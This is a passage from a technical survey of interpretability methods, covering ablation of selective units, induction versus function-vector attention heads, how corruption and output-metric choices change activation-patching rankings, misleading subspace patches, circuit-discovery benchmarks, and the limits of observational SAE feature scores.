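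Probes did best on units that were either much more or much less active on the target class than on others, but removing most of these groups had little effect on the correct class's rank in the network's output. The rank dropped most when the removed units were both highly selective for the class and highly active in general. Removing that group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places for pictures of bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, no group in any layer caused a drop of more than 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, some other groups also mattered.

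The units that are inactive on the target class resemble unit C in the four-unit example, whose inactivity identified the concept. Ablation is a poor test of whether a network uses such inactivity, because setting a unit to zero on pictures of bookcases changes very little if it is already near zero on them. Zeroing may also make highly active units look too important, as with unit D. The experiment is good evidence that probe accuracy does not predict ablation damage, but weaker evidence that the network uses none of the groups whose ablation caused no damage.

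Scores based on a unit's effect on the output may select better targets for ablation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on a vision transformer's activations with others trained on estimates of how much each activation contributes to the output. For each method and each of ten classes, it removed the part of the network that correlated most with the class. In later layers, removing the parts chosen by contribution caused damage significantly more specific to the target class. The most active features in those layers often worked against the correct answer.

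All these experiments test what a trained network relies on. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) emphasises that ablation can't show whether a network would perform just as well if it had never developed selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does seem to help a network learn during its first few passes through the data.

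### Two scores for attention heads

Research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information from earlier in its input, has raised similar problems. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

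Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning. In the models they followed through training, induction heads and more than 75 per cent of in-context learning developed during the same short early period. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, and almost eliminated it in those made only of attention layers. The researchers had no ablations for their large models and described the evidence for those models as correlational.

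Other researchers had found heads that seemed to do something more abstract. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, the outputs of these heads form a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score.

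For the induction score, the input is a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, followed by the same sequence again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. Let $A(x, y)$ be the share of its attention that head $a$ gives to token $y$ while the model processes token $x$. The head's score is

$$S_I(a) = A(r'_1, r_2) + A(r'_2, r_3) + \dots + A(r'_{50}, r_{51})$$

with $r_{51}$ standing for the first token of the repeat. In other words, the score adds up the attention on whichever token came next the first time. Yin and Steinhardt averaged it over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. The score is observational. It depends only on where a head attends, so it would be the same if later layers ignored the head's output.

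The function-vector score is interventional. For a task $t$, the researchers first calculated a head's mean output, $\bar{a}^t$, over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the mean:

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

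Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer $y$. A head scores well if its usual output for the task makes the correct answer more likely even though the examples are useless. This is a form of denoising that uses an average activation over many prompts instead of one clean activation.

In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both scores. In the other five, the two lists shared 5 to 15 per cent of their heads. Lists this short can easily share no heads by chance. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so 2 per cent is a single head. In the models with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, and two random lists of that length would share no heads about two-thirds of the time. Induction heads usually appeared in earlier layers than the other group and formed much sooner in training, which is better evidence that the two groups are distinct.

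The two scores are nonetheless related. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function-vector score. Among 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, which is too low for a top-20 list but well above average.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with means. They then measured few-shot accuracy, the usual meaning of in-context learning, on 19 tasks, using prompts with ten examples. They first removed heads from the top of each ranking. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. The effects of removing function-vector and induction heads became more alike as more heads were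 removed.

The correlation between the scores can produce this pattern. Suppose 20 heads support few-shot learning and eight of them are among the top 100 by induction score. Removing all 100 would lower accuracy because of those eight, but the whole group would look important.

To separate the effects, the researchers repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When they removed function-vector heads, they likewise skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now had about the same effect on few-shot accuracy as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused large losses. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two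 kinds of head had similar effects. The main findings also held with other replacement values.

This result is strong evidence that large models can do these tasks without most of their induction heads. Exclusion leaves heads that score highly on both measures in place, so it can't show whether those heads support few-shot learning by copying tokens, representing the task, or both. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the shared heads' contribution to function vectors because heads that score highly only on the function-vector measure matter by themselves.

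The comparison also gives function-vector heads an advantage. Their score measures how much they help with few-shot prompts, and the ablation tests few-shot performance. The scores come from 26 tasks and the test uses a separate set, but both sets involve the same kind of behaviour. A ranking based on that behaviour should do better on this test than one based on copying random tokens. The comparison between induction heads and random heads avoids this problem.

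Another experiment tested whether the function-vector heads were sufficient for the tasks. The researchers summed the mean outputs of the top 2 per cent of heads and inserted the result into the model while it processed prompts with shuffled answers, using the outputs of random heads as a control. In most models, inserting the sum restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling.

The way the heads develop during training may explain why their scores are correlated. In seven Pythia models, induction heads formed around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, so induction heads may help more early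 in training than in the finished model. Another mechanism that forms at the same time could also explain the improvement.

### Changing the measure of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure of in-context learning. They compared the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and write it so that a higher value means more benefit from context:

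$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered $D$ more than removing function-vector heads did, even with exclusion, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This was the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy, where function-vector heads had mattered more. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either group lowered $D$ little more than removing random heads did.

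The subtraction helps to explain the reversal. If removing a group of heads raises the loss by $\delta_{50}$ at token 50 and by $\delta_{500}$ at token 500, then

$$\text{change in } D = \delta_{50} - \delta_{500}$$

An ablation that raises the loss equally at both positions leaves $D$ unchanged. Suppose removing one group raises the loss by 0.20 at both tokens, while removing another raises it by 0.05 at token 50 and by 0.15 at token 500. Removing the first group does more harm at each position, but only removing the second changes $D$, lowering it by 0.10.

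Results from *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper repeated the ablations on a standard model and two variants, one that gained layers during training and one that applies the same layers repeatedly. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more than removing induction heads did, but that damage then largely levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. All three models also showed the same reversal between few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference. A small change in $D$ is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant for ordinary text.

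The two studies contradict each other less than their headline claims suggest. Olsson and colleagues explicitly distinguished few-shot learning from the fall in loss over a text, and chose the fall in loss because it was more general. But they expected the two to be linked, and gave examples of induction heads in a large model that helped with translation and simple pattern matching. These examples show that a head can take part in a more abstract task, but not that the model would fail at the task without it.

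Other behaviours depend much more on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they could predict only from patterns earlier in the input. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The task is close to the copying that defines an induction head, so the result is evidence about pattern completion but not about few-shot learning in general.

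Removing the same heads can even affect two answers to the same task differently. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed the top 1 or 3 per cent of induction heads from Llama 3.1 8B during tasks in which each input belonged to a "pattern" or a "non-pattern" class. The model then recognised fewer pattern examples. Results for non-pattern examples were mixed and followed a different trend in a Qwen model. As with the bed unit in AlexNet, averaging over the whole task would hide some of this difference.

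### High induction scores and actual dependence

Training can make induction heads easier to detect without making a model rely on them more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of three sizes on four data mixtures, using equal compute for each mixture. One mixture contained only natural text. The other three also included short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy. The copy was in the same order in one mixture, reversed in another, and randomly in either order in the third.

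Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer and measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks. The table shows the percentage change from the intact model, followed in brackets by the change after removing the same number of random heads.

| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
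| With forward copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both kinds | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text lost the most when their top heads were removed. In the two smaller sizes, the added copies had made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, so the models with stronger signs of induction depended less on their top heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copies led several heads to learn the same job, so that others could still do it when the best ones were removed. They did not test this by tracking the heads through training.

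The largest models support a weaker conclusion, because the score and the ablation agreed at 1 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained on natural text had earlier and higher peaks in induction score than the others, and also depended most on its induction heads. The smallest models are hard to interpret because removing random heads improved one of them by 17 per cent, which suggests a lot of noise.

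The 19.5 per cent loss in the largest natural-text model also looks inconsistent with the near-random effect that Yin and Steinhardt found in models above 1 billion parameters. Differences in method could explain the discrepancy. Sabry and Belz removed induction heads regardless of their function-vector scores, so some of the loss may come from heads that also act as function-vector heads. They also took one head from every layer, whereas Yin and Steinhardt ranked all the heads in a model together.

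Heads with similar scores can have different effects even when the training data is unchanged. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured the top induction head in each of eight small models and found scores between 0.87 and 0.98. Removing that head significantly reduced in-context copying in three models but had weak or undetectable effects in the GPT-2 family. Where the paper instead removed the feed-forward block in the same layer, the damage was comparable or larger. A high induction score identifies a head that attends in the expected way, but other parts of the layer may matter at least as much for copying.

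Scores based on data from outside the model can be even less informative about which components the model depends on. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked heads by how closely the structure of their outputs matched recordings of human brain activity during a pattern task. This ranking correlated only weakly with the effects of activation patching. Removing heads in order of brain similarity did less damage than removing them in order of either of the paper's other two scores.

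Researchers need to check that their measure can detect damage before they treat a lack of damage as evidence that a head is unimportant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked 324 heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity data, by how well their attention recovered known links between genes. The best five had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58. Yet disrupting the attention of the top five or ten heads left the model's AUC for predicting the effects of switching genes off unchanged, at about 0.70.

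The paper concludes that the model spreads this information across many components. But the AUC also stayed at 0.704 when the researchers zeroed the feed-forward blocks in one layer or in three, so the measure may have been insensitive to damage. Huang recommends using a continuous measure that is not already at its floor or ceiling, and comparing the removed heads with similar heads on data that was not used to select them. On the word-copying task in GPT-2 small, removing the five heads that Huang selected did significantly more damage on new data than removing matched controls.

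## Choices inside causal scores that change the ranking

"Causal effect" can refer to any of several scores. Two researchers can intervene on the same attention heads in the same model and rank them differently because they chose different inputs, interventions or output measures. Such differences partly explain the disagreement about induction heads.

### The choices in one patching run

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case. The model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Suppose a researcher uses activation patching to find the attention heads that produce this answer.

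The researcher first needs a corrupted prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, while replacing all three names with unrelated ones removes the relevant information. The researcher can also keep the words and add random noise to the vectors that represent them. The pair of prompts determines what patching measures. *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from IOI. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, patching finds components that favour the right name over a random name, which may not be all the components that produce the right name.

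The researcher then decides what to overwrite (one head, several layers or a single direction within a layer) and what to replace it with. The researcher also decides how to measure the output, for example by the probability of "Mary" or by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

### Corrupting the prompt

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter by looking for the heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had linked to IOI. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three. This is probably because replacing the second "John" changes which name is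 the answer, while replacing the first two names changes the names but not their positions.

Corrupting the prompt with noise also gave different results from swapping words in it. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of five feed-forward layers produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. The peak was much weaker when the subject was replaced, such as with "The Colosseum" instead of "The Eiffel Tower". Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For arithmetic in GPT-J, however, swapping sometimes gave the sharper result.

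Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible rather than adding noise, because noise may disrupt the mechanism under study. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they gave a similar share to the new right name, but after noise they gave 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

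### Probability and logit difference

The output measure can change the ranking even when the corruption stays the same. Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models recall a fact about a subject mainly while processing the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL by patching feed-forward layers, again in groups of five, at every position in the prompt. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the corresponding sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject.

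| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that patching the last token had more effect than patching the middle ones. The probability results support Meng and colleagues' proposal under both corruptions. The logit difference results support it only weakly for swapped subjects, and for noise, patching the middle tokens had more effect than patching the last.

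Probability and logit difference can disagree because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, is not linear. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the right one is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. Suppose a corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5, which gives the original answer a probability of 0.03. Restoring one head raises the logit difference by 2, and restoring another, which suppresses the answer, lowers it by 2.

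| Change in logit difference | Change in probability, starting from 0.03 | Change in probability, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.153 | +0.381 |
| −2 | −0.025 | −0.381 |

The two heads have equally large effects on the logit difference. But when the probability of the right answer starts at 0.03, the helpful head appears six times as important as the suppressing one. A probability can't fall below zero, so no suppressing head could lower it by more than 0.03. Noising has the same problem when the probability starts near one. If the clean run gives the right answer a probability of 0.97, removing a suppressing head can raise it by at most 0.03.

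GPT-2 small has two heads that noticeably suppress the right answer in IOI. After a swap, the right answer had an average probability of 0.03. Patching one of the suppressing heads changed that probability by −0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of −0.027, so probability missed this head, while logit difference detected both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and probability missed both heads, but logit difference still detected them.

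The same curve can reverse the order of two helpful components. Suppose the logit difference starts at −3.5 on every prompt. Component X raises it by 4 on one prompt in four and does nothing on the others, while component Y raises it by 1.5 on every prompt. Y raises the logit difference more on average (1.5 against 1.0), but X raises the probability more on average (0.15 against 0.09). This may account for part of the reversal in GPT-2 XL.

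### Strengths and weaknesses of logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, mainly because the logits are roughly a linear function of the running sum to which every component adds. A component that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore gets a score of 1 whatever the other components do. But adding 2 to the answer's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

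Logit difference also cancels effects that both answers share. A head that makes every name more likely helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John, so subtracting one logit from the other removes its effect. Accuracy can also distort the ranking when several components each contribute a little, because it may assign all the credit to the one that happens to push the right answer into first place.

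The main weakness of logit difference is that it can rise because the wrong answer becomes less likely, not because the right one becomes more likely. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3.5 and the corrupted run one of −3.5. A patch that simply broke the model, leaving it with no preference between the names, would give a logit difference of 0. The normalised patching score would then be

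$$\frac{0 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 0.5$$

so the component would appear to restore half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer separately for this reason.

Some behaviours don't come down to a choice between two answers. For these, researchers can use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens $t$:

$$D_{KL}(P_{clean}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{clean}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{clean}(t)}{P(t)}$$

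KL divergence is zero when the patched run gives exactly the same probabilities as the clean run, and it grows with any difference between them. It also helps check a proposed set of important components when some of the model's components suppress the right answer. A set that leaves out the suppressing components can match or exceed the full model's logit difference and so appear complete, but KL divergence penalises an excess as well as a shortfall. However, it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as a shift in punctuation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since they take little extra computation once the model has run, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single measure.

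### A case where two measures agreed

Changing the measure does not always change the ranking. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They copied one head or neuron at a time from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much closer the base model came to the tuned one.

One study compared two measures on Llama-3.1-8B, using an instruction to write in capital letters. The first was KL divergence from the tuned model's output. The second was how closely the model's internal activations aligned with a direction associated with following the instruction. The two measures gave nearly identical maps of important heads and neurons, and most of the top 20 heads and top 200 neurons were the same.

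Several features of the experiment made agreement likely. Both measures compare the base model with the same tuned model on the same kind of prompt. The researchers had chosen the layer for the internal direction by testing where steering along it best restored the behaviour, so they already knew the direction affected the output. They studied only six instructions for which this worked well. Writing in capitals changes almost every word, so this change probably accounts for most of the KL divergence. The result shows that rankings can be stable when two measures track the same large change in behaviour, but it covers only one task in one model.

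Changing the intervention had a much larger effect in the same study. The researchers kept the internal measure fixed and transplanted either a component's activations or its weights. Transplanting activations mainly picked out heads and nearby neurons in the middle layers, while transplanting weights mainly picked out neurons in early layers, and the top-ranked lists overlapped little. Sun and colleagues argue that both lists are right, because the early neurons contain much of what the extra training changed and the middle-layer heads pass the resulting signal on. Estimating effects from gradients instead of measuring them exactly also changed the lists. For the weight transplants, about two-thirds of the top 20 heads were the same under both methods.

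### What replaces the activation

Besides zero- and mean-ablation, researchers can use resampling, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and so feeds false information to the rest of the network. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared these options and a fourth, using each neuron's most common value, in three language models and one image model (ViT). The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after they replaced the activations of a random half of the attention neurons.

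| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled (least harmful version) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

The three constant values gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, unlike the massive activations described earlier. Resampling generally did far more damage, but with 90 per cent of RoBERTa's neurons replaced, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest prediction error of any method.

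Pochinkov and colleagues resampled from random characters, tokens, pixels or generated text, which differ much more from the original input than the matched prompts in activation patching do, so matched prompts should cause less damage. Because the researchers chose the neurons at random, their experiment shows how the replacement value changes the amount of damage, but not how it changes a ranking.

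### Patching several layers together

Patching several layers at once can reveal effects that no single layer has alone, but it can also make weak evidence look strong. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching adjacent layers together with the sum of their separate effects, which would be equal if the effects added up. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the peak for single layers was fairly weak, but the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

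One possible reason is that the layers perform part of the computation jointly. Another is that patching the whole group stops corrupted information from passing between its layers. In either case, the score measures the effect of patching the whole group, so a peak centred on layer 16 does not show that layer 16 itself is important. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

### Patching a single direction

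Researchers can also patch less than a whole component. Information may lie along a direction that combines many neurons, so they change only the activation's position along that direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$a_B^{patched} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching the activation along a direction from one prompt into another can change the output in the expected way even though the model does not normally use that direction. For patching to have an effect, the activation along the direction must differ between the two prompts and be able to influence the output. A direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts: one that differs between the prompts but has no connection to the output, and one that is connected to the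 output but dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on normal prompts.

A network with three hidden units illustrates this. For an input $x$, the units and the output are

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

so the output equals the input, and the signal passes entirely through $h_3$. The first unit varies but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. Let $v$ point equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have transferred the input, although it did not touch the unit that carries it. Replacing both $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely would give $(5, 0, 1)$ and leave the output at 1.

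Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In IOI, some heads send later heads a signal about the position of the repeated name. The researchers searched automatically for a direction that would reverse this signal when patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They measured success as the percentage reduction in the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one, where 100 per cent means that the average difference fell to zero.

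In the feed-forward layer between the two groups of heads, patching the best direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent. Patching the whole layer raised it by 8 per cent, so the model did slightly better. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. In a similar test on a direction in the transformer's running sum after the same layer, the reduction fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, so patching a direction can also identify a signal that the model uses.

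The search could find many misleading directions. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the running sum, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect that sum. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components. They think it unlikely that the patch instead disturbs one of two real signals that normally cancel out, because many layers would have to contain signals that cancel exactly.

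### Benchmarks for finding circuits

Because researchers have so many ways to calculate a causal score, several groups have tried to compare them on common tests. Mueller and colleagues built one for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. A method scores the connections, and the researchers keep the top-scoring fraction $k$ as the circuit $C_k$. They replace everything else with activations from a matched second prompt and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

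$$f(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. They repeat this for circuits of different sizes and summarise the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better when higher, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is better when closer to zero. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, and replacing everything lowers it to −3. A circuit containing only helpful connections might reach 6, a faithfulness of 1.5, while one that also includes the suppressing connections reaches 3, a faithfulness of 1. CPR favours the first circuit, and CMD favours the second because it behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues regard both as valid goals that earlier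 research had often mixed together.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) uses this benchmark to compare existing methods with eight new ones from three teams. Many of the methods use edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections. Some versions add integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs to reduce the errors from using a single point. The last row of the table shows a submission by Nikankin and colleagues, which discards connections whose effects change sign between samples of the data and chooses among the rest by optimisation.

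| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CMD | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | Llama-3.1, multiple choice: CMD | Llama-3.1, multiple choice: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| EAP, matched prompt | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| EAP with gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 1.22 |

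On the multiple-choice task, the submission by Nikankin and colleagues had the best CPR of these five methods and by far the worst CMD. On IOI, four methods were almost tied on CMD but differed widely on CPR.

The CPR and CMD values cannot come from the same circuits. For any one set of circuits, CMD must be at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, yet several rows have a CPR near 1.9 and a CMD near zero. The researchers probably selected the connections with the largest positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The same method can therefore produce different circuits depending on how its scores are used.

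The benchmark also shows how the replacement value affects rankings. EAP did better with values from a matched prompt than with means in all 11 combinations of model and task on CMD, and in nine on CPR. But the test also used values from matched prompts, which favours methods that do the same. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that researchers could check directly whether a method ranked the right connections first. On this model, the mean version had an AUC of 0.78 and the matched-prompt version 0.73. The difference is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that part of the matched-prompt version's lead comes from the test's use of matched prompts.

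No method was best across all tasks and models. One that scores entire paths through the network had a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.35 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Another, which scores whole components with averaged gradients, had the highest CPR for multiple choice in Llama-3.1 (1.87). On IOI in the same model, it reached only 0.42, while Nikankin and colleagues' submission reached 2.39.

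Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always produce a better circuit than estimating it. On IOI in GPT-2, patching each connection separately gave a higher CPR than EAP with gradients averaged over inputs (2.30 against 1.85), but in Qwen-2.5 it gave a lower one (1.21 against 1.63). A circuit keeps many connections at once, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

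Mondorf and colleagues submitted an average of scores from four methods, which had the highest CPR, or tied for it, on all three tests they entered, although these covered only the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues consider such combinations promising. Averaging can reduce errors specific to one method, but it can't correct for a poor choice of prompts, because all four methods used the benchmark's fixed pairs of prompts.

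## Sparse autoencoder features: association against intervention

Researchers usually rank SAE features by how closely their recorded activations follow a behaviour, then intervene on the model by steering with the top features or ablating them. This assumes that a feature's association with a behaviour predicts its effect on that behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that recorded activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, even to a first approximation.

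### Identical data, different effects

Let $H$ be a layer's activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Its first-order effect, or attribution, is the average over prompts of the edit times the gradient:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, whereas the edit made by ablation varies because it removes whatever the feature contributes on that prompt.

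In one of the paper's examples, a layer has two coordinates that are always equal, so $H = (X, X)$, and the output depends only on the second, so $F(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly. A linear probe that reads only this coordinate has a slope of

$$\frac{\text{cov}(X, X)}{\text{var}(X)} = 1$$

and predicts that adding 1 to the coordinate will raise the output by 1. The actual effect is 0, because the output ignores the first coordinate.

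More data would not help. A second network whose output is $x_1$ would have exactly the same activations and outputs on every natural input, yet steering its first coordinate would have an effect of 1. The same is true of a whole family of networks,

$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

in which the effect is $t$. The recorded data are therefore consistent with an effect of any size and either sign. Correlation, mutual information and probe accuracy are identical for all these networks, so none of them can reveal which effect is the true one.

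The general proof uses the same construction. Let $V$ contain all the directions along which the observed activations differ from one another, which in the example is just the diagonal $(1, 1)$. Take any $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $x_0$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_0)$$

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so the data stay the same. But it changes the gradient by $\zeta$ everywhere, and so changes the attribution by $\bar{u}\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies entirely within $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to produce any attribution. Unit D in the four-unit example was an extreme case because it never varied.

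The theorem assumes that the average edit lies at least partly outside $V$ and that the network's response can be almost any smooth function. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. Such a high figure was almost inevitable because they analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, which can differ along at most ten of a layer's thousands of dimensions. A larger dataset might cover many more dimensions. The theorem also does not establish how well observational scores predict effects in real models, since a score can help predict an effect without determining it.

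### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A probe makes a definite prediction about an intervention: its slope times the average change in whatever it reads. If $\rho$ is this prediction, its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column below is the exact change in output, averaged over inputs.

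| Source of error | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, $s$ | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable, $c$ | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of edit and gradient, $e$ | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The curvature term, which the paper calls the Stein residual, arises because a probe fits a straight line across inputs, while the gradient is the local slope at each input. For example, if the output is $x^3$, the line through its values at −1 and 1 has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. The term is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution with variance in every direction. SAE features are far from normally distributed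 because they are zero on most inputs.

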